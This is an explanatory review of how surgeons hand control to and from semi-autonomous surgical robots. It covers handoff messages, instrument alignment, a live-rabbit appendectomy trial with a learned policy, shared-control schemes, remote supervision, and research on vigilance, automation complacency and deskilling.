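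Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, point out that engineers can plan safe reactions to some complications in advance, but that after an unexpected event the surgeon has to take over and steer the robot to a safe position. They also note that a robot inserting a needle should be stiff while it pierces the skin and softer afterwards. An arm holding its position should also give way slightly, because this is gentler on moving tissue than locking.

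If a robot uses a learned policy, movements left over from its last plan could also reach the instrument just as the surgeon takes control. *HELP* (2026) describes a fleet of non-surgical robots whose software deletes the remaining movements as soon as it receives a takeover signal. The robot then stays on standby until it is synchronised with the operator's controls. A surgical robot would need a similar standby state, a time limit on each standby period, and a plan in case no surgeon arrives in time.

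### What the handoff message should contain

A surgeon who has been looking at another patient needs an explanation as well as an alarm. The best evidence for this comes from a driving experiment. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, converted a da Vinci surgical console to steer a simulated car. Fifteen drivers typed messages on a phone, with their heads outside the console, while the car drove itself. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the driver had to take over. In two of the four scenarios, the alarm was false because the pedestrian was on the pavement.

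After each scenario, the drivers answered questions about what had caused the emergency and what was around them. In the last two scenarios, drivers with better answers had fewer collisions, with correlations of −0.60 and −0.55. Drivers took control in a little under three seconds on average, and how quickly they did so made no detectable difference to collisions. Across all four scenarios, the link between understanding and collisions was weak and may have been due to chance. Drivers who avoided a crash may also have found it easier to remember the scene. Still, the experiment suggests that a surgeon could gain more from a clear explanation than from taking the controls half a second sooner.

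None of the sources gives a complete message for surgery, but together they suggest most of what it should contain:

- **Which patient and robot need help.** This matters as soon as one console can control several robots.
- **Why control is changing.** Depending on the scenario, 20 to 40 percent of the drivers failed to identify the cause of the emergency.
- **The stage of the operation and the next planned action.** Roh and colleagues' robot already announces the next action.
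- **The patient's condition.** The same patent includes a database of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and bleeding before and after each action.
- **What each instrument is holding, and how hard.** *The robotic PIANO* warns that extra controls can worsen performance if the surgeon can't see the force, the state of the system or a failure.
- **Who has control, who can override the robot, and who will rescue the patient if the handoff fails.** The same review treats these permissions as part of a safe design.
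- **How long the hold is safe, with a suggested response.** Sheridan and Hennessy wanted alerts to come with suggestions, and a surgeon with two patients waiting also needs the time limits to decide whom to help first.

Nobody can absorb all of this while an artery is bleeding, so in an emergency the first line might give only the room, the word "bleeding" and what the grasper is holding. The rest could appear while the surgeon reaches for the controls.

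### Taking hold of the instruments

When a robot has been working alone, the surgeon's hand controls are unlikely to be in the same position as the instruments. Ferraguti and colleagues warn that the surgeon may have to compensate mentally for the mismatch and may move the robot unintentionally. In a crisis, such a movement could injure the patient.

The da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) is a set of hardware and software for experimenting with da Vinci arms. Its documentation, dVRK's *PSM teleoperation*, describes a way of matching the controls that mostly imitates the commercial robot:

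1. Motors turn the hand control until it points the same way as the instrument does on the screen. By default, dVRK requires the two to be within 5 degrees of each other.
2. The surgeon wiggles the fingers slightly to show that they are on the control, which has no sensor to detect them.
3. The software records where the hand and the instrument are. From then on, the instrument copies the hand's movement from that starting point, so their positions don't have to match. The software also stores the small remaining difference in angle so that the instrument doesn't jump.
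4. The instrument's jaws gradually open or close to match the surgeon's grip. The software can't move the surgeon's fingers, so it limits the speed of the jaws until the two agree.

The surgeon can also press a clutch to reposition the hands without moving the instrument.

Gradually matching the jaws to the surgeon's grip could be dangerous after an autonomous step. If the robot is gripping a bleeding artery and the surgeon takes over with open fingers, the jaws will slowly release it. A robot built for supervised autonomy should probably keep its grip until the surgeon has squeezed the control to match. The research software also doesn't check whether an arm is near the end of its range, where it can move unexpectedly.

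Ferraguti and colleagues describe an earlier drilling system that reacted slowly because the controls and the robot had to synchronise first. Their own design switches at once and limits the effect of any mismatch between the two. The software tracks the energy that damping removes from the robot's motion as the level of a virtual "energy tank". A correction that would add energy has to draw on the tank, and the software blocks it if the tank is at its minimum level. The software also caps the level, since a large reserve could permit unstable movements. These limits keep the switch from setting off growing oscillations. The team tested the design on a robot that inserts needles into a phantom.

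Aligning the controls accounts for only part of the delay. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), the operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to gain effective manual control of an industrial robot that had already stopped.

Everyone involved should know who has control before the first movement. The da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer. This is a useful condition for transferring control, but it can't show that the surgeon has understood the picture. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of 30 people doing non-surgical tasks with two robot arms, the handles gave a tactile cue when the robot intervened. A similar cue could help a surgeon whose eyes are on the tissue. The team at the table would need a separate signal, such as a light on each arm.

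### Giving control back in the rabbit appendectomies

Once the surgeon has dealt with the problem, the robot may not be able to continue, because the surgeon may have moved the tissue, added a clip or skipped ahead in the plan. Before the robot resumes, the system has to check that it can work from the current state of the scene, the instruments and the arms.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a September 2026 experiment on live rabbits, is the most informative test of this kind of handoff. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota trained a policy to remove the appendix with two robot arms. A surgeon gave the demonstrations without a robot, operating on four live rabbits with ordinary keyhole instruments. Sensors on the instruments recorded their rotation, tilt and depth and how far their jaws were open. In each animal, the surgeon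 rehearsed the cut several times without electric current before dividing the appendix. The team recorded 1,003 attempts and kept 849, which lasted 135 minutes in total.

The operation had four phases. One instrument approached and grasped the appendix, then lifted it. The other approached, closed its jaws on the tissue and cut it with electric current. The policy's input covered only the last 0.2 seconds, which was too short to identify the current phase, so that information had to come from another source.

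The policy performed much worse when it received the wrong phase. In the simulator, it lifted the appendix and closed the jaws in the right place in 81 percent of 16 attempts when given the correct phase, but success fell to 25 percent when software predicted the phase from video. On a dead rabbit, the predictor typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. The team therefore had the surgeon supply the phase by pressing a key in the live tests.

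The team then tested the policy on four other live rabbits in a single day. Each time, the surgeon put the instruments in place, compared their starting state with the range in the demonstrations, and handed control to the policy. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
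| Time under policy control | 34.2 seconds | 16.8 seconds | 14.7 seconds | None |
| Time the policy applied current | 4.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | None |
| Outcome | Completed | Completed | Completed | Aborted at the handoff |

In the three completed operations, the policy worked from the first approach through the cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. It could apply current only if its signal passed a threshold, it had made two requests in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's safety switch allowed it. The jaws were closed at every recorded moment of cutting. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

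A robot arm with several joints can put an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in different ways, some of which leave little room to move. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm with its joints bent in one of these ways. Software that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and people finished the operation by hand.

Comparing the instruments with the demonstrations probably could not have revealed this problem, because hand-held instruments have no robot joints. Passing the comparison was not a strict requirement either, since two operations succeeded with two of the six measurements out of range. A better check would also test whether the arms can reach everywhere the next step requires. The abort supports the rule that both the surgeon and the software must clear the robot before it resumes, since the surgeon considered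 the arm ready but the joint software stopped it.

Two of the experiment's weak points were recognising the phase and handing over control. The policy's movements succeeded in all three animals where it had the chance to make them, but three successes are too few to estimate its failure rate. The surgeon also had to follow each operation closely enough to tell the system the current phase, which left no time for another patient.

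The team also measured how far each instrument's shaft strayed from its entry point in the abdominal wall, since a large error can strain the tissue. In that day's records, the error never exceeded 0.84 mm under policy control, and every error above the 5 mm safety limit happened while a person was teleoperating the arms. People may have had harder movements to make, but the result suggests that a robot should keep its safety limits active after the surgeon takes over.

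### Sharing control without a full handoff

A full transfer gives the surgeon the most freedom, but it also requires the surgeon to understand the scene and match the controls. There are three less drastic arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the surgeon does | Main drawback with several robots |
|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | Makes every movement | The other patients lose the surgeon's attention |
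| Blended control | Moves the instrument while the robot guides or corrects it | It still needs the surgeon's hands |
| Approval of each action | Accepts or rejects what the robot proposes | Frequent interruptions |
| Spoken correction | Tells the robot what to change | The surgeon still has to watch closely enough to give the right instruction |

The simplest way to blend control is to weight the surgeon's and robot's commands and add them, as *Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool* explains. If the surgeon's command has weight *a*, the robot's can have weight 1 − *a*, and the instrument follows the sum. This works when the two commands roughly agree. But if the surgeon steers left around an artery and the robot steers right, equal weights could send the instrument straight into it.

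*Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, by Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues, describes a system at the German Aerospace Center that avoids this kind of averaging. The system puts an invisible cylinder around the planned path. When the robot leads, the cylinder's radius is zero and a virtual force pulls the instrument along the path, though the surgeon can speed it up or slow it down with the hand control. When the surgeon leads with assistance, the instrument moves freely inside the cylinder and meets resistance at its wall. In manual control, the cylinder follows the surgeon's hand, so it offers no resistance.

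The cylinder widens or narrows gradually to avoid a sudden change at the handoff, and the surgeon has to acknowledge each change of mode. Hagmann and colleagues used the system in training exercises to move pegs and to stitch. These experiments show that the method can work, but not that surgeons take over better with it.

User studies suggest that guidance has both benefits and limits. In *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, non-experts noticed failures faster when they could feel the guidance as well as see it. They also trusted the system more, but reported more effort and were no faster or more accurate at the task. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (2025), a new one-handed form of control made expert surgeons more accurate at positioning a needle in a model eye.

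Guidance can also disappear when a person most needs it. In a study reported in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026), 20 volunteers moved a ring along a wire with a simulated da Vinci arm. The guiding forces worked only while the ring was near the wire, so if it came off, the volunteer had to put it back without them.

Approving each action keeps the surgeon's hands free, but STAR's operator had to approve a stitch about every three minutes. Spoken correction may be less demanding, since SRT-H can accept a short verbal instruction and carry on. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-holding robot that accepts optional spoken commands. A separate safety layer limits the resulting movement, and the surgeon can override it. With several robots,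 each command would also have to specify which robot it is for, because "move left" could harm a patient if the wrong robot followed it.

*Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs, 2017) compared several of these arrangements. Ten engineering students commanded a two-armed robot by ordering single small movements, tracing a path for it to follow, or naming a whole action. In a fourth condition, the robot did the task alone. One exercise, also used to train surgeons, was to move three rings across a pegboard.

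| Control method | What the person specified | Average time | Average drops per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Single small movements | 272 seconds | 0.15 |
| Leap Motion, which tracks the hands | A path | 360 seconds | 1.30 |
| Omega hand controller | A path | 121 seconds | 0.20 |
| Hydra hand controller | A path | 108 seconds | 0.20 |
| Speech | Whole actions | 77 seconds | 0.20 |
| None | Nothing; the robot worked alone | 61 seconds | 0.70 |

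Spoken supervision took 16 seconds longer than full autonomy and avoided one drop in every two runs. For a simple straight cut, the robot was most accurate alone. These results favour giving the robot routine movements and having the surgeon choose the actions in harder tasks. But the students always used speech to command whole actions and hand controllers to specify paths, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of speaking from that of giving larger commands. A dropped ring is also much easier to recover from than a torn artery, and each student used only two of the five interfaces.

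### When the surgeon is in another room or city

A surgeon who covers several operating rooms might use one console for all of them. HELP's fleet has a central gateway that sends the operator's commands to the robot that needs them. In a hospital, a routing error would move instruments in the wrong patient. The console should therefore show which patient's robot it controls, disconnect from one robot before connecting to another, and require confirmation in between.

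Distance delays both the video the surgeon sees and the commands the robot receives. Some lag occurs even when both are in the same room. In informal tests of the dVRK software, it was about 100 milliseconds, or 20 when the software also used the speed of the hand. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 km through optical fibre, and processing the video and routing the data add more delay.

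The rabbit robot's controller allowed instruments to move at up to 50 mm per second. An instrument moving that fast travels 10 mm during a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds, and farther while the surgeon reacts. STAR requested a new plan after tissue had moved just 3 mm. The fastest protections, such as limits on force and position, therefore have to run on the robot itself, while a distant surgeon is better suited to answering questions and approving plans.

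Delay can also make force feedback unstable. A surgeon who pushes and doesn't yet feel resistance naturally pushes harder. When the resistance arrives late, the surgeon pulls back too far, and the instrument can start to swing. *Two-Layer-Based Multiarms Bilateral Teleoperation Architecture* (Minelli, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a shared energy tank to prevent this in a system with several arms. The tank keeps the movement stable, but the surgeon still sees a delayed picture.

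If the connection fails completely, the robot needs a response that doesn't depend on the surgeon. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) tested a non-surgical arm that detects a lost or badly delayed connection and finishes the current task by itself. Roh and colleagues' patent proposes either continuing the operation or doing the minimum to look after the patient until the connection returns. Continuing is sensible if the surgeon was only watching. But if the surgeon had taken over because the policy was failing, finishing the task would return control to that policy. The robot should therefore record why the surgeon took over, and go to a safe hold if the policy was failing.

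Someone at the bedside also has to be able to act before the supervising surgeon does. In HELP's fleet, an on-site operator can use a portable keyboard to force any robot into the takeover state, and the software locks a robot while the operator resets the scene. The equivalent in an operating room is a stop control that works without the network, used by someone who also knows how to release a grip and remove an instrument safely.

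Stopping the robot is not enough when a patient bleeds. The person at the bedside may also have to press on the vessel or clear the blood, and someone may have to move the robot away and open the abdomen. *The robotic PIANO* describes the bedside team as indispensable and suggests that concentrating control at the console may work well in planned dissection but fail during stapling, severe bleeding or recovery from a fault.

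Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) write in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* that separating the surgeon from the patient changes how the team communicates and what the surgeon notices. They recommend training in teamwork and in readiness to resume direct control. Everyone interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot carried out the surgery.

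The skills required at the bedside largely determine how much of a surgeon's time the arrangement saves. If every room needs someone who can open the abdomen and repair an artery, every room still needs a surgeon. A hospital could instead give each room an assistant who can control bleeding for a few minutes and keep one surgeon nearby to come and operate, but that surgeon could reach only one patient at a time.

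## What watching does to a surgeon's readiness to act

A surgeon who takes over from a robot may have spent the previous hour watching it without touching an instrument. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the Second World War, first radar operators and later pilots, power-station crews and drivers. They have found that a person who has only been watching tends to take over less well than one who has been doing the work, and that a more capable machine can make this worse. Few of the experiments involved surgeons, so applying them to surgery takes some judgement.

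### Attention fades within half an hour

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more and more of the jumps during the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

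Vigilance usually declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a monotonous task in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent in 30 minutes. Performance then levels off, according to *Underload on the Road*, and a decline is more likely when targets are rare and the task demands little. A good surgical robot would create these conditions because real emergencies would be rare.

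People whose attention has faded also tend to find something else to do. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes drivers in this state as likely to start tasks unrelated to driving. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had been looking at a phone.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* outlines two main explanations. One is that people become less aroused, meaning less awake and alert, as a dull task goes on. The other is that sustained watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. If low arousal is the cause, giving the surgeon more to do should help, but if watching drains mental resources, extra tasks could make the decline worse.

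Surgeons may find it easier to stay attentive to an operation than Mackworth's subjects did to his dial. His signals were brief and there was nothing else to look at, whereas a video of an operation gives a surgeon plenty to follow. A surgeon who moves between four robots would also have more variety than one who watches a single robot all morning, but would see only part of each operation.

### Watching gives less understanding than doing

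Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a 1995 experiment, people planned car journeys with help from an expert system. Some made every decision themselves, some shared the decisions with the system, and others only watched it decide. When the system failed, the people who had only watched took longer to make their next decision. Their answers to questions showed that they had understood the situation less well, although they had noticed much the same facts. The experimenters attributed this to the change from actively working things out to passively receiving them. People who had shared the decisions lost less situation awareness than those who had only watched.

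The same could easily happen in gallbladder surgery. A surgeon who clears the tissue around the ducts learns how they connect by pulling on them and seeing what moves. A supervisor who watched a robot do this may remember seeing two tubes but be less sure where they lead.

In driving experiments, people who do other things while the automation drives end up less aware of the road than people who drive manually. A surgeon with several robots would likewise be constantly attending to other patients. The console might add to the problem. *The robotic PIANO* points out that immersion in the console's picture can give the surgeon more detail of the operation while weakening cues from the room.

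People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated how aware and ready they were, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving. So a handoff shouldn't depend only on the surgeon confirming they are ready.

### Trusting a robot that is usually right

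In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer, manage the fuel and watch software that monitored the engines, all at once, in a simple flight simulation. The volunteers were supposed to catch the engine faults that the software missed. They caught only about a third of them when the software's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only job was to monitor the engines caught nearly all of them.

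Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later research in 2010 and concluded that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not prevent it. This is a serious problem for supervising several robots, because the arrangement is meant to let the surgeon attend to other things. A trial with one surgeon and one robot could therefore make supervision look much safer than it would be with four robots.

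Surgeons may be more likely to trust a robot too much as it becomes more reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. No surgical robot is nearly that reliable, but a surgeon who has seen 200 uneventful operations could easily start to treat the next one as safe.

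Robots that learn could make people even more trusting. Researchers first identified excessive reliance in people using simple automation, which gives the same output for the same input. Macnamara (2026) argues that people may be especially susceptible with AI because many systems adapt to new inputs and imitate an expert's decisions. Knowing about the problem does not seem to be enough to avoid it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes a trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI still followed its wrong advice, though Sánchez rates the evidence on this kind of harm as limited.

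Experience with a robot can also make people wait longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched mobile robots run into difficulty and decided when to intervene. Novices stepped in when they saw an obvious sign of trouble, such as a robot stuck near a wall. More experienced users waited until the robot was closer to failing because they expected it to recover. Waiting avoids needless interruptions if the robot often recovers, but next to a bile duct it uses up time the surgeon may need to act.

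Surgeons can also come to trust alarms too much. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) tested people in simulated air traffic control who had both advanced automation and simpler software that highlighted aircraft that might come too close. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing that the advanced automation had failed, apparently because they relied on the highlights to decide where to look. A surgeon with a bleeding detector might likewise look only at patients for whom it has raised an alarm.

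### When more automation makes failures worse

In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) describes a trade-off he calls the lumberjack effect. The more the automation does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much of the work the automation did, then correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

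| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The experiment most like surgery is by Li, Wickens and colleagues, who had people control a simulated robot arm. It showed some of the largest benefits in routine work and the greatest loss of situation awareness.

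The meta-analysis suggests that the most damaging change is from automation that only presents information to automation that chooses actions. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments, because the others that included the change had no data on manual performance after a failure. The researchers also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, so the correlations don't show how much worse people performed. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

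Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find it. They have also argued that laboratory results are a poor guide to complex systems, which differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepted that the meta-analysis included few real operators in complex settings, but replied that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested how people cope with failures.

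The evidence is weakest for experts in complex settings, which include surgeons, but it would be unwise to assume that surgeons are immune. The pattern is a reason to leave some choices to the supervising surgeon. For example, the surgeon could choose where each clip goes and let the robot place it. That would keep the surgeon thinking about the anatomy, but each choice would also take attention from another patient.

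### Touching the controls is not the same as having control

The largest body of evidence on takeover times comes from automated driving. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

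These times usually end when the driver first steers, brakes or takes the wheel, but good control comes later. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The more recent experiment with a car driven from a da Vinci console is consistent with this, since how quickly people took the controls made no detectable difference to how often they crashed.

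Experiments with robot arms also show that a person can have control without understanding the situation. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, the operator took over from a stopped robot and tightened a bolt by hand. This succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, but in the other the arm collided with itself and the operator did not notice.

Few researchers seem to have timed surgical injuries to the second, but some experiments with surgical robots give an idea of how much time a supervisor would have to react.

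| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The back of the lens capsule jumps forward and tears | A fraction of a second |
| STAR's needle passes through the bowel | 0.5 seconds |
| Huang and colleagues' detector raises an alarm after a failure begins | About 1 second |
| A driver first responds to a takeover request | About 2.7 seconds on average |
| A learned policy applies the current that divides a rabbit's appendix | 3.0 to 4.6 seconds |
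| An operator gains effective control of a stopped industrial arm | 3 to 10 seconds |
| A driver steers steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds |
| A patient with a cut bile duct develops symptoms | Often days |

These numbers come from very different tasks, so adding them up would not give a reliable takeover time for surgery. But they show that a supervisor can't take over fast enough to prevent the fastest injuries. Only approval beforehand or an automatic limit on the robot could prevent those.

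A surgeon who takes over after the robot has cut the wrong duct can at least recognise the injury and start the repair sooner. Readiness matters most for problems that develop over tens of seconds or minutes, such as moderate bleeding or a dissection slowly going off course. For these, understanding the problem is likely to take longer than reaching the controls.

### What workload scores measure

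Researchers usually measure the effort of supervising a robot with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task. *Reimagining partial thickness keratoplasty* (2024), a study of an eye-surgery robot, lists its six questions, which ask how mentally demanding the task was, how physically demanding it was, how rushed it felt, how successful people were, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt. Many studies simply average the six answers. *Identification of Cognitive Workload during Surgical Tasks with Multimodal Deep Learning* (2022) describes a surgical version, SURG-TLX, which keeps the questions on mental demand, physical demand and time pressure but replaces the other three with questions on task complexity, stress and distractions.

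People generally find it easier to supervise a robot than to steer it. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a construction robot. Their average workload score was 61.7 out of 100 when they controlled every movement and 32.9 when the robot did part of the work. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) is closer to the job of a surgeon with several patients, because its 16 participants sometimes had to monitor something else while they placed objects with a robot arm. Their average workload score was 32.5 with a joystick and 18.3 when they only told the arm where to go, and the extra monitoring slowed them down less in the second case.

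In most studies of surgical tasks, automation reduced the surgeon's workload. Colan and colleagues list several in which a robot moved the camera or suctioned away blood. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, people also finished faster when a robot handled the suction. An exception is *AutoCam* (2025), a pilot study in which six people tried an automatic second camera. They reported no significant difference in workload and, on average, found it more frustrating than the ordinary view.

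In all these surgical experiments, the person kept doing the main task while the robot helped with a secondary one. The experiments show that a robot can be a useful assistant, but they do not test whether a surgeon who has been watching can take over the main task.

A supervisor's low workload score is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the surgeon has attention to spare for another patient or has stopped paying attention. In the 2014 meta-analysis, more automation tended to lower both workload and situation awareness. The questionnaire also averages a whole task into one number, so an operation with 19 dull minutes and one terrifying minute may get a moderate score. Manfredi and colleagues add that automation can reduce the work of seeing and handling while increasing the work of monitoring and coordination.

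Physiological measures can track changes during the operation. *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse* describes blink rate, drifting gaze and pupil size as standard signs of workload, concentration and fatigue. The suction robot used electrical signals from the scalp together with eye tracking to estimate when the surgeon was under strain, and offered help at those moments. Its estimates were right 80 percent of the time, so a hospital that used such a system to check on a supervisor once a minute would get about 12 wrong estimates an hour.

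Eye tracking can show whether the surgeon is looking at the patient, but not whether the surgeon understands what is there. *Automated intracorporeal tool exchange with the Symphera multi-tool prototype* compared two surgeons' operations on pigs with and without a device that changes instruments automatically inside the body. The surgeons looked at the monitor 86.0 percent of the time with the device and 78.1 percent without it, though the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined both surgeons' results. The surgeons in Tel Aviv whose view of the ducts experts found inadequate had looked straight at the ducts and still recorded the view as good.

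In a more direct test, a robot would work uneventfully on a phantom or in a simulator for half an hour, then fail without warning. Researchers could measure how long the surgeon takes to notice, to make the first correct movement and to bring the problem under control, and how much damage happens meanwhile. *The robotic PIANO* suggests recording handover time and the time to detect and recover from errors.

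### Losing the skill to operate

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator who once ran the process by hand now takes over only when something has gone wrong. This requires more skill than routine running, but the operator has fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors may do well because they learned the job before automation, an advantage their successors will not have.

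The problem would be acute in surgery. Suppose a surgeon supervises 500 gallbladder removals a year, all in patients with a low risk score, and takes over only the difficult ones. At the rate in Roy and colleagues' data, about one in 27, the surgeon would take over 18 or 19 operations a year. Nearly all would be hard, and the surgeon would start most of them partway through, so a trainee could hardly learn surgery from such a caseload.

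The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to point out these growths. The AI was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months or so after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

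Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that relying too much on AI might partly explain it.

The design can't show that AI caused the fall in detection, because no similar group of doctors went without AI throughout. Something else that changed over those months could explain part of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the team adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.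 In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez also treats it as an early signal.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have reallocated their skills rather than simply lost them. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. However, those are the skills a supervising surgeon needs to take over from a robot.

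A later trial was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
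|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

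Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. When the researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect on them may have worn off. Even if the effect does fade after doctors stop using AI, a supervising surgeon would have to take over in the middle of a day spent watching robots, which is closer to the Polish situation.

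Two smaller pieces of evidence favour AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* comments on a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors might have improved over that time anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better results, but they studied only six doctors.

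None of these studies tested whether doctors lost hand skills. The AI pointed out growths, while the doctor still steered the camera and removed them. A surgical robot would also take over the dissecting, clipping and stitching, so the colonoscopy results could understate how much skill a supervising surgeon might lose.

### Keeping a supervisor ready

The most obvious precaution is to have surgeons do some operations entirely by hand. For colonoscopy, Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend planned periods without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. This approach has some experimental support. In 1996 Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who briefly returned to manual control in a flight simulation were better at noticing automation failures afterwards. That experiment measured attention over minutes, so it can't show how many operations a surgeon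 needs each month to stay skilled.

The manual operations should include easy ones as well as hard ones, so that the surgeon remembers how normal tissue feels and how a normal operation progresses. They would reduce the time the robots save, because a surgeon who is operating by hand can't supervise the robots at the same time. A hospital that counts on the full savings will be tempted to cut the manual operations first.

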